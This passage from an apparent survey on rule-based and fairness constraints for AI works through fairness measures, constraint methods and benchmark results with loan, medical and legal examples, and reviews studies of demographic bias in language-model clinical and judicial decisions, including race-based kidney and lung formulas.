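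Ten cases are too few for a reliable accuracy rate, and most came from a journal that publishes legally interesting decisions. Routine cases rarely reach a court, so the researchers had no public record of them to use for testing. The system might do much better on routine cases, but people need the least help with them.

### Leaving the open questions to people

Supporters of formalization reply that a program needn't settle the open terms. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026) describes a framework, based on Hart's legal philosophy, that sends only "easy cases" with straightforward rules to a logic engine. In Boven and colleagues' system, a lawyer instead of a language model could fill in the yes/no answers, and the program would still handle the dates, presumptions and exceptions.

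In their contract study, Wang and colleagues propose a more selective version. When a statement doesn't follow from a clause, a solver can search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the result. In the confidentiality example, a lawyer might then only need to say whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, instead of reviewing the whole derivation.

Medicine could use a similar division of labour. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Reasoning*, by Marcos, Tzavellos and Nanda, describes a design in which a language model extracts evidence about a drug and a program weighs the reasons for and against prescribing it. In the paper's example, which uses the weight-loss drug semaglutide, the program returns "prescribe" for a patient with obesity alone, "withhold" for one who also has a history of depression, and "undecided" for one with a stomach or bowel condition. The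 undecided case goes to the doctor with the reasons on both sides. Marcos and colleagues haven't yet tested the design. Its verdicts also depend on a judgment written into the rules, that psychiatric harm is severe enough to override the drug's benefits but digestive harm is not.

Simpson and colleagues argue that formalization moves uncertainty from each decision to the moment when people write and approve the rules. This helps when one interpretation will govern thousands of cases, because experts can debate it once and record their choice. It helps less with a question such as what a particular director should have known, which someone has to answer afresh in every case, and people may answer differently. In the contract study, two annotators following the same written guidelines disagreed on 19% of the examples, mostly about whether a statement needed an unstated assumption. If two lawyers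 disagreed in the same way, the solver would derive different results from the same contract, each by a valid proof.

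## Fairness requirements imposed as constraints

Software can check one record against a staging table or one tax bill against a statute, but a fairness constraint applies to a whole set of decisions. Refusing a loan to one woman who would have repaid it doesn't break such a constraint, but refusing far more such women than men can. Developers therefore enforce it by changing how a model learns or by adjusting many of its decisions together. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found fairness constraints in 20.7% of the GitHub projects it examined, more than any other method used during training.

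### Three measures and a loan example

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on loans for people in two groups, A and B. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the lender approves an applicant, and Y = 1 mean that the applicant would repay.

- **Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B).
- **Equal opportunity** requires equal approval rates among people who would repay: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B).
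- **Equalized odds** requires equal opportunity and also equal approval rates among people who would default: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, B).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds as alternatives to demographic parity.

Suppose 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B will repay a loan. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people. This satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, because every repayer gets a loan and no defaulter does. But it violates demographic parity, because the approval rates are 60% and 40%. To satisfy parity, the lender would have to knowingly reject some people who will repay or approve some who will default.

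| Approvals in each group | Mistakes in A | Mistakes in B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 repayers refused | None |
| 50 | 10 repayers refused | 10 defaulters approved |
| 60 | None | 20 defaulters approved |

Any approval rate from 40% to 60% leads to 20 mistakes among the 200 applicants, and rates outside that range lead to more. Parity also permits unfair decisions. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could choose carefully in one group and accept unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match.

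Because real models make mistakes, equalized odds conflicts with another reasonable requirement, that an approval should be equally reliable in both groups. Suppose a model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. In group A, it approves 48 repayers and 8 defaulters, so 86% of those approved repay. In group B, it approves 32 repayers and 12 defaulters, so only 73% repay. According to *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness* (Kestel and Kern, 2025), the two requirements can both hold only if the predictions are perfect or the groups have the same repayment rate.

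The conflict between these measures remains even with better scores. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) considers scores calibrated in every group, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 repay, whichever group they belong to. It proves that a single approval threshold still can't, in general, make approvals equally reliable across groups. If a larger share of group A's approved applicants have very high scores, a larger share of them will repay.

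### When the records are wrong

Now suppose that 50 people in B would repay, but the records show only 40. The other ten borrowed from a company that recorded late payments as defaults. A model can learn to refuse that company's customers, and its decisions then match the records exactly. It approves 60 people in A and 40 in B.

According to the records, the model approves every repayer in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds perfectly. In fact, it refuses 10 of the 50 people in B who would repay, and none in A. Approval rates differ by 20 percentage points under demographic parity, but this measure can't separate the half caused by bad records from the half caused by a real difference in repayment.

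Hardt and colleagues warn that the measured outcome may be unreliable or biased. They also prove that even accurate statistics can't show why groups differ. In one scenario, the most accurate score uses a feature that indicates someone's group, such as the languages spoken at home. In another, it uses only wealth or income, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. The two scenarios can produce identical statistics for group, score and outcome. Any constraint that uses only those statistics must treat them alike, although most people would judge them differently. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend using their measures to find possible problems, not to prove that a system is fair.

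### Putting a price on unequal treatment

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies a fairness constraint. Their algorithm chooses a classifier to minimize, and a set of prices λ to maximize,

error + Σ λₖ × (violationₖ − allowanceₖ)

where each k is one part of the constraint, such as "A's approval rate may not exceed the average". The algorithm trains a classifier, measures the violations, raises the price wherever a violation exceeds its allowance, and trains again. It stops when neither a new classifier nor new prices would change the total by much. The final system makes each decision with one of the classifiers from these rounds, picked at random.

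A demographic parity constraint works like a penalty for approving people in one group and a reduction in loss for approving people in the other. Suppose a classifier decides loan applications from two equally large groups, A and B. A wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, and the constraint adds 0.1 to the loss for each approval in A and subtracts 0.1 for each approval in B. For an applicant in A with probability p of repaying, the expected loss is (1 − p) + 0.1 for approval and p for refusal, so the classifier approves people in A if p is above 55%. The same calculation gives a threshold of 45% in B. An applicant with a 50% chance of repaying would therefore get the loan in B but not in A.

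This example assumes that the classifier has information about which group an applicant belongs to. The algorithm needs that information only during training. Without it, the classifier can still favour features that are more common in one group.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets covering income, reoffending, the bar exam and occupations in the Netherlands. Almost all the methods they compared, including older ones, greatly reduced the difference between groups with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was the Dutch data, where errors rose the most.

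The software toolkit AIF360 now includes a version of this method. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes that the difference between two groups can reach twice the allowance the developer enters. With an allowance of 2 percentage points, for example, one group can be 2 points above the average and the other 2 points below, a difference of 4 points.

### A different threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and adjust the score that a loan applicant needs. For equal opportunity, they set each group's threshold so that the same share of repayers is approved in every group. Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates for defaulters, which one threshold per group usually can't achieve. They therefore use two thresholds per group, always approving applicants above the higher one and approving those between the two with some fixed probability.

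They applied these rules to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. Their hypothetical lender makes money on an applicant whose chance of repaying is above 82%.

| Rule | Share of the maximum possible profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

When the lender used the same threshold for everyone, Black applicants who would repay were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would repay. Equal opportunity removed this difference and reduced profit by about 7%. Equalized odds reduced profit more because the scores predicted default less accurately for some groups, and the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the group that was hardest to classify. Applicants who would repay also became slightly less likely to get a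 loan, whatever their group.

The profit figures are only illustrative because Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan. They chose this definition to make the differences between the measures easier to see.

### Constraining a whole batch of image labels

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied models that label what people in photographs are doing. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but a model trained on them labelled the cook as a man in only 16% of the photographs it identified as cooking. The researchers call this bias amplification. If the new photographs have the same share of male cooks as the training set, the model must be mistaking male cooks for women more often than the reverse.

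The constraint requires the share of men in the model's output for each activity to be within 5 percentage points of the share in the training data. The software labels the whole batch, finds the activities that break the constraint, adjusts their scores for "man" and "woman", and labels the batch again, up to 100 times. The table shows results on test photographs for activities and for a separate task of labelling objects that appear with people.

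| Measure | Activities: before → after | Objects: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias amplification | 0.042 → 0.025 | 0.040 → 0.021 |
| Activities or objects outside the 5-point margin | 149 → 102 | 38 → 16 |
| Performance on the labelling task | 24.14% → 24.01% | 45.40% → 45.38% |

Bias amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no change in performance. However, about two thirds of the activities that violated the constraint before still violated it afterward. In the cooking example, the share of men rose only from 16% to 20%.

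The adjustment adds the same amount to a label's score in every photograph, so it can't identify which cooks the model got wrong. It also uses the training data as its target, so a model that reproduced a two-to-one imbalance exactly would satisfy the constraint, even if the imbalance came from which photographs people chose to put online.

### Fairness rules in a logic-based loss

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, wrote fairness rules for Logic Tensor Networks, the fuzzy-logic method described earlier. They sorted women and men separately into five levels of credit quality. Under each rule, the model should predict default for a woman at a given level if and only if it does so for a man at the same level. On simulated data in which women's records were less accurate than men's, training with these rules cut a measure of disparity from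 0.64 to less than 0.001.

Real datasets don't record anyone's true credit quality, so for three of them, covering income, credit risk and reoffending, the researchers divided each group into fifths by the model's own predictions. The rules then require the same decision for matching fifths, such as the top fifth of each group. This pushes the model towards demographic parity even if the groups' outcomes actually differ. The method met the researchers' fairness thresholds, and its accuracy was on average 7.1% higher than that of another neural network with fairness constraints.

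The logic itself may contribute little to such results. Kestel and Kern trained a network to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance, then trained it further with the rule that changing a person's recorded race should not change the prediction. They expressed the rule once in fuzzy logic and once as an ordinary penalty.

| Version | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
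|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 79.1% | 13.0 points | 9.1 points |
| Fuzzy logic | 79.2% | 8.8 points | 4.5 points |
| Ordinary penalty | 79.4% | 9.1 points | 4.7 points |

Both versions halved the equalized odds gap without losing accuracy. The smaller parity gap is harder to interpret, because coverage actually differed by 11.6 points between the groups. Kestel and Kern see convenience as the advantage of logic, since a developer can add another requirement by writing another formula. Either way, the rule remains a soft constraint. Kestel and Kern know of only four neuro-symbolic methods for reducing bias, so most of the evidence on fairness constraints comes from methods without logic.

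### Do the gains hold up in recent benchmarks?

Early studies used different data, measures and settings, which made their results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) noted that researchers had no common toolkit or benchmark for training networks under fairness constraints. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (2025) cites Hort and colleagues, who found that methods for reducing bias were ineffective in a significant number of cases.

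Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They tested 13 fairness methods on seven image datasets, tuned each method separately for each dataset, and averaged the results over five training runs. They did the same for an ordinary model with no fairness method, which earlier studies had often neglected. This baseline matched or beat many of the specialized methods.

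Two of the methods, GapReg and MCDP, add a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between groups, so they are the closest to the constraints discussed here. On test data, GapReg made predictions worse for both groups on five of the seven datasets, and MCDP on four. The table shows one of these datasets, where the model has to recognize malignant skin lesions in younger and older patients. AUC measures how well the model ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, with 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking.

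| Method | AUC, worse-served group | AUC, better-served group | Equalized odds score (100 = no gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | 84.7 | 88.8 | 86.8 |
| GapReg | 82.6 | 85.6 | 98.2 |
| MCDP | 80.3 | 83.4 | 99.5 |

MCDP scored almost perfectly on equalized odds, but it ranked lesions less accurately in both groups. A model that never flags a lesion would score a perfect 100, so the near-perfect scores may be partly because these models flagged few lesions in either group.

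The penalties didn't always hurt performance this much. In a task to recognize wavy hair in photographs of celebrities, GapReg raised the equalized odds score from 81.9 to 93.9 and lowered accuracy by only about one point. On another set of skin images, MCDP improved the ranking for both light and dark skin.

RandAugment, which was not designed for fairness, was the method that most reliably helped both groups. It randomly distorts training images, for example by rotating them, to give the model more varied data. Tan and colleagues found that it improved results for both groups on all seven datasets, and they recommend trying it before specialized methods. Their averages show that the performance gap between the groups widened slightly on five of the seven, because the better-served group gained more. A developer who considered only the gap would reject RandAugment on those five datasets,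 even though both groups did better with it.

They also caution against a popular test in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds despite misleading backgrounds. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness there but did much less for real groups of people. Studies that rely on this test may therefore exaggerate what the methods can do.

### New populations and unnamed subgroups

Some gains disappear even on new data from the same source. Tan and colleagues chose settings using one part of each dataset and then tested the models on another part. DFR, which has no explicit fairness penalty, improved results for both groups on the first part of all seven datasets, but on the second part of only two. For MCDP, the number fell from four to two. Many of the improvements were small, so some were probably due to chance.

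A model can violate a fairness constraint when it is applied to a different population, even if its error rates stay the same. For example, a lender that achieves demographic parity by approving half of each group could lose that parity when the applicant population changes.

| Group | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 60 | 5 of 40 | 50 of 100 |
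| B | 35 of 40 | 15 of 60 | 50 of 100 |

The lender then opens a branch in a city where 60 of 100 people in B would repay. At the same error rates, the model approves 52.5 of those 60 repayers and 10 of the 40 defaulters, so B's approval rate rises to 62.5%. If A's stays at 50%, the two rates differ by 12.5 points and the model no longer satisfies parity. A model that satisfied equalized odds would still satisfy it in the new city if its error rates stayed the same, but they might change, for instance if people there have kinds of jobs that were rare in the training data. Agarwal and colleagues prove their guarantee only for new people from the same population as the training data.

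A fairness constraint protects only the specified groups, so a model can satisfy it and still treat subgroups within them unequally. Suppose a lender must give equal treatment by race and by sex to applicants who would repay, and there are 50 such applicants in each of the four combinations of race and sex.

| Repayers approved | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 80% |
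| Group B | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 80% |
| Total | 80% | 80% | |

Both constraints hold exactly, yet among applicants who would repay, the lender refuses 40% of the women in A and 40% of the men in B. The lender could include all four combinations in the constraint, but adding age, disability and region would produce hundreds of groups, many with only a few people. The error in estimating a group's approval rate is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so in a dataset of 10,000 people, the estimate for a subgroup of 100 is about ten times as uncertain as the estimate for everyone.

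Kestel and Kern describe measures for large collections of subgroups. One of them, multi-accuracy, requires that

|E[c(X) × (Y − score)]| ≤ α

for every subgroup on a list. In the simplest case, c(X) is 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else. Since the average runs over the whole population, small subgroups get weaker protection. If a model underestimates repayment by 10 percentage points for a subgroup that makes up 5% of applicants, the left side is only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which passes if α is 0.01.

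Tan and colleagues measured only one attribute in each dataset, so their experiments provide little evidence of how often subgroups that the constraint doesn't name end up worse off. For example, the skin-lesion results by age don't show whether a method helped or harmed women.

### The levelling-down objection

Suppose a screening model detects 90% of cancers in group A and 80% in group B. Developers can close the gap by finding more cancers in B or by missing more in A. If they lower A's rate to 80%, the model satisfies equal opportunity but misses 10 more of every 100 patients with cancer in A, without helping anyone in B.

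Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They object to cases in which one group's loss doesn't produce another's gain. They argue that common fairness measures encourage such losses because they are based only on the difference between groups, not on how well each group does. In medicine, an accurate diagnosis is valuable in itself, so making diagnosis less accurate for some patients harms them just to improve a fairness score. They add that levelling down can stigmatize the groups it is meant to help and wastes an opportunity to improve their situation.

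The benchmark by Tan and colleagues shows that the problem is common. Their test results cover 90 combinations of method and dataset. Compared with the tuned baseline, both groups did worse in 39 combinations and better in 29. In 9, the gap narrowed because the worse-served group gained and the other lost, and in the remaining 13 it widened. Many of the differences are under one point, so chance accounts for some of them. The count also includes general methods such as RandAugment, and the results would look worse without them.

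Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints instead. A hospital could require the model to detect at least 88% of cancers in every group. Group A already meets this standard, so the developers have to improve detection in group B. If they do so only by lowering the threshold for B, more healthy people in B will get false alarms. The hospital still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional cancer detected, but missing more cancers in A no longer helps it meet the fairness requirement.

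One reply is that some benefits are scarce. If a clinic can scan only 100 people, giving a place to B means denying one to A, so A's loss does produce B's gain. Such cases fall outside the objection as Mittelstadt and colleagues define it. The reply applies to jobs, university places and limited scans, but not to the accuracy of a diagnosis, which a hospital can improve for one patient without reducing it for another.

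Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds by pointing to the incentives it creates. Without a constraint, a lender may find it unprofitable to learn how to assess a small group, and qualified people in that group are harmed as a result. Under equalized odds, poor predictions for the small group reduce the lender's profit on everyone, so the lender has a reason to collect better data. The argument is more convincing for a lender, which bears much of the cost, than for a hospital whose patients would receive worse diagnoses while the developers improved the model.

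### When a constraint corrects biased records

A stronger reply is that a constraint may appear to reduce accuracy only because accuracy is measured against flawed records. If the records understate how many people in group B repay, a model that departs from them may make better decisions. Blum and Stangl (2019) show in *Recovering from Biased Data* that fairness constraints can sometimes produce this improvement.

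In a hypothetical case of the same idea, 60 people in group A and 50 in group B would repay a loan, and the model can recognize all of them from their applications. The records are correct for A, but for B they show only a random 20 of the 50 repaying. The model can't distinguish those 20 from the other 30, so it learns that such applicants repay 40% of the time. If it is trained only for accuracy, it refuses all 50.

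An equal opportunity constraint requires it to approve the same share t of recorded repayers in both groups. According to the records, the number of mistakes is then

60(1 − t) + 20(1 − t) + 30t = 80 − 50t

The terms count the repayers refused in A, the recorded repayers refused in B, and the approved people in B whom the records wrongly list as defaulters. The total is lowest at t = 1, so the model approves all 50.

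| Model | Accuracy according to the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 75% |
| Equal opportunity | 85% | 100% |

A developer who relied on the records would conclude that the constraint had lowered accuracy by five points, when it had actually removed every mistake.

The result depends on the errors in the records being random. In the earlier example, the missing repayers all came from one company, so the model could learn to refuse them. The model already satisfied equal opportunity according to the records, so the constraint would change nothing. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate classifier is fair and meets a robustness condition, and that the bias in the records stays within certain limits.

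These proofs show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. A developer usually can't tell from biased records alone whether the conditions hold. Checking them requires finding out how the errors arose or collecting reliable outcomes for a sample of people. The same constraint could correct an injustice in one dataset and make diagnoses worse in another, and the measured loss of accuracy could be the same in both.

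### Why language models are harder to constrain

A lender's model makes one decision per applicant, so counting approvals is easy. A language model may instead write a paragraph of advice, and someone has to decide what to count, such as whether it recommends a specialist or how serious it makes the symptoms sound. The developer also may not know which group the user belongs to. Masking tokens can't enforce a fairness constraint, because no single token violates it.

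If the model only answers yes or no, developers could in principle use its probability of "yes" as a score and set a threshold for each group. This requires usable probabilities. Tan and colleagues left the large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, out of their medical tests because these models didn't provide calibrated probabilities. Developers could also adjust a whole batch of answers together, as Zhao and colleagues did with image labels, but a chatbot has to answer each user before the next question arrives.

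Most of the available measurements concern models that answer simple questions about images, and they mainly show the size of the gaps between groups without a constraint. On the wavy-hair task, the difference in accuracy between men and women was 6.8 points for the small tuned baseline, 4.5 for Gemma 3 27B and 20.8 for LLaVA-1.6 34B. Gemma had the smallest gap but was less accurate than the baseline for both groups. Its accuracy was 72% for the worse-served group, compared with 84% for the baseline.

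Larger models were not consistently fairer. Averaged over several datasets, the gap grew from 3.9 points in the smallest LLaVA model to 7.3 in the largest, but shrank from 10.5 to 3.2 across the same range of Gemma models. These are all older open models, so the gap sizes may not apply to current ones.

The benchmark also includes two methods for reducing bias in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. On the wavy-hair task, FairerCLIP barely changed the accuracy gap between groups, from 16.0 to 15.6 points. SFID reduced it to 13.7 points, but accuracy fell from 67.4% to 66.4% for the worse-served group and from 83.4% to 80.1% for the other. There is much less direct evidence on what happens when developers constrain a group statistic in text-only language models. Results from classifiers are a poor substitute because they don't show whether a model that recommends specialists equally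 often for each group also gives equally accurate reasons.

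## Clinical and legal rules as a check on bias and as a source of it

Most clinical and legal rules, unlike fairness constraints, don't mention groups of people, but they may still make decisions more consistent across groups. For example, the tax code's age limits for a dependent child don't depend on race, so a program that applies them correctly gives two children of the same age the same result.

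### Why a rule might reduce bias

Without a rule, anything in a patient's notes can influence a decision, including race, income or sexuality. A rule specifies which facts count, so if it doesn't refer to race, two patients with the same relevant facts get the same result whatever their race.

A rule protects people from a model's bias only in the cases it settles. Suppose a model recommends a scan 20 percentage points less often for one of two groups with the same symptoms. If a guideline settles 70% of cases and the model treats the rest as before, the gap falls to 30% of 20, or 6 points.

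As with the staging table, a rule can't help patients whose notes the model misreads, and the model may misread one group's notes more often than another's. Open-ended words in a rule, such as "severe", also leave room for bias. Some rules themselves treat groups differently, and enforcing them makes the model apply that difference more consistently.

### The same case with a different label

Researchers measure this kind of bias by giving a model the same case several times and changing only the description of the patient. In 2025, Omar and colleagues did this with nine language models and 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended mental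 health assessment about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others, and advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified the differences.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o had done so in 41–73% of cases for comparable groups.

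Deciding who needs a mental health assessment is largely a matter of judgment, which may be why the labels had such a large effect. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, found a similar pattern when they tested 12 models on 100 invented cases of dizziness. Labels affected mental health referrals most when the diagnosis was unclear, and less when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. But the effect was in the opposite direction. The models referred Black transgender women 12.2 points less often than patients with no label, so one fixed adjustment couldn't have corrected both sets of results.

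Psychiatry allows a sharper comparison because its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, lists criteria for each disorder. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 576 cases that fully met the criteria for anorexia and 576 ambiguous ones. Ten older models diagnosed anorexia in nearly 100% of the clear cases, whatever the patient's race or sex, but the results for the ambiguous cases were very different.

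| Patient's label | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latino | 7.4% | 71% |

The size of these gaps is doubtful. None of the ten models diagnosed depression in any of the 720 answers about white women, though they did so for about half of the white men. Such complete agreement among different models suggests that the wording of the cases may also have differed between groups, although it was reportedly identical within each matched pair.

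Neither the dizziness study nor the anorexia study gave the models a rule. Their results suggest that labels matter less when the facts point clearly to one answer. A guideline that clarifies the criteria still can't make a patient's notes less ambiguous.

### Pain guidelines in the prompt

Few experiments add a guideline and measure the change in bias. In the most direct one, *Beyond Binary Audits*, Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard (2026) asked four models how many weeks of opioid painkillers to prescribe after surgery, using ten cases. Each case appeared with eight combinations of race and sex and 20 combinations of risk factors, such as a history of depression or of taking opioids. The models answered once from memory and once with ten passages retrieved from 77 pain guidelines. The search didn't use the patient's name, race or sex, so those details couldn't affect which passages the model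 received.

The table shows how often all eight versions of a patient received the same answer when the choices were one, two or four weeks, or none of these.

| Model | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 90.5% |

Three of the models became much more consistent. GPT-4o-mini became less consistent, but it had previously treated everyone alike mainly by making the same mistake. Without the guidelines, it chose two weeks almost 90% of the time. Experts had given a correct answer, one week, only for the cases without added risk factors. On those cases, GPT-4o-mini was right 10% of the time without the guidelines and 56% with them.

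A model's answer may vary at random between versions of a case, so a change doesn't necessarily reflect bias. The three GPT models showed no significant differences between groups, with or without guidelines, so for them the guidelines mostly affected variation that didn't follow race or sex. Only Llama showed significant group differences without the guidelines, and these disappeared when it had them. Without guidelines, a quarter of Llama's answers contained no usable dose. The guidelines eliminated nearly all of these failures, which may explain part of its gain in consistency.

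The benefit also depended on details that should not matter. When the only choices were one week or four, guidelines did not make GPT-5.4 more consistent. When the researchers reversed the order of the passages in the cases without added risk factors, it agreed to prescribe in only 86% of those cases, although prescribing was right in all of them.

There may be little racial bias left for pain guidelines to remove. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, compared how 17 models treated patients of four races and two sexes. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a difference that survived correction for the number of tests. Any differences in pain ratings were small, but the smaller study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 points in opioid decisions. The choice of model and settings mattered far more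 than race or sex. Depending on that choice, the same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. A shared guideline might therefore do more to make hospitals agree than to make one model treat its patients equally.

### A standard scale that still leaves room

Emergency departments already use a kind of rule, the Emergency Severity Index, which sorts patients into five levels by urgency and the resources they will probably need. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five models to assign levels to more than 9,000 cases based on hospital records, then changed the patient's gender and first name. The level changed in 9.9% of cases for GPT-4.1-Nano and in 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

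Some of those changes favoured neither sex. Nemotron changed its answer most often, but its changes went against men only slightly more often than against women. When DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer, it gave the woman the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. Every version used the same scale, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have been worse without it. It does show that a model using a standard scale can still be substantially biased when it has to judge what a patient will need.

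When asked to reason step by step, four of the five models changed their answers more often, and all five agreed less with the levels recorded at the hospital. By contrast, *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) reports much less bias in triage, and sometimes none, when models reasoned first. Step-by-step reasoning therefore can't reliably replace a rule that fixes which facts count.

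*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) included a rule in its prompt telling models to use only clinical severity and to ignore race, insurance and housing. Every run included this instruction, so the study can measure the bias that remains but not the instruction's effect.

### Precedent and a sympathetic defendant

Under the rule of precedent, judges should follow earlier decisions on the same legal question. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested whether this rule constrains a language model. They gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case portrayed the defendant as sympathetic or unsympathetic and had the lower court either follow precedent or depart from it.

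Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the human judges had shown the opposite pattern. The Tech.co news article *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* reports that GPT-4o followed the law in over 90% of cases, compared with 85% for law students in an earlier experiment.

This fits the idea that a rule leaves less room for irrelevant traits, but the evidence is indirect. Every version included a precedent, so the study doesn't measure the effect of adding one. It tested a single case on a model from 2024, and a sympathetic portrayal is different from race or sex. Sympathy is also sometimes relevant, since a judge may properly consider a defendant's circumstances at sentencing. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran want AI to support human judgment, not replicate it.

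A model that follows precedent closely will also follow a precedent that was unfair to some group. The same problem arises in medicine, where some formulas used race as an input. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, criticize the related claim that judges become more objective if they use language models to find the ordinary meaning of legal texts.

### The race multiplier in kidney tests

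Muscles produce a waste product called creatinine, which the kidneys remove from the blood. Doctors use its level to calculate an estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, a measure of how well the kidneys work. Healthy young adults have an eGFR of around 100. A widely used formula from 2009 calculates it as follows for men whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if the patient is Black

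The last factor raised the result for every Black patient by about 16%. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* traces it to the conjecture that Black Americans had higher creatinine because they had more muscle. In 2021, researchers published a replacement that they had fitted without race:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Take a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, which is four times 0.9.

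| Formula | Recorded as white | Recorded as Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 18.6 | 21.5 |
| 2021 | 19.7 | 19.7 |

In the United States, an adult who isn't on dialysis starts building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once the eGFR is 20 or lower. Under the old formula, this man qualified if he was white but not if he was Black. A Black man had to wait until his eGFR before the multiplier fell to 17.3. If it was falling by 3 points a year, he started about 11 months later than a white man with the same blood test results. The American transplant network has since barred race-based formulas and had hospitals restore waiting time to Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed.

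Software that enforced the 2009 formula would have delayed every Black patient in this position. A solver would have done the arithmetic correctly, and a check on the output would have found no violations. The same check would have flagged a model that omitted the multiplier as breaking the rule.

Dropping race also has drawbacks. Non-Black patients like the man in the example get a slightly higher result than before, so some qualify later. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which leaving race out of an eGFR formula underestimated kidney function more in Black people than in white people. An estimate that is too low could lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug that the kidneys clear.

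### Lung tests and the meaning of normal

Lung tests used race to define what was normal. A patient blows into a spirometer, and the doctor compares the volume of air with the value expected for someone of the same age, height and sex. According to *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*, older formulas multiplied the expected value by 0.88 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients. Equations published in 2012 replaced the multipliers with separate reference groups, but still predicted values 10–15% lower for African Americans.

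Suppose a clinic treats anything below 80% of the expected volume as impaired, and a patient whose expected volume is 4.0 litres before adjustment blows 3.0. That is 75% of the expected volume, so the patient counts as impaired. The 0.88 multiplier lowers the expected volume to 3.52 litres, which raises the patient's result to 85% and classifies it as normal.

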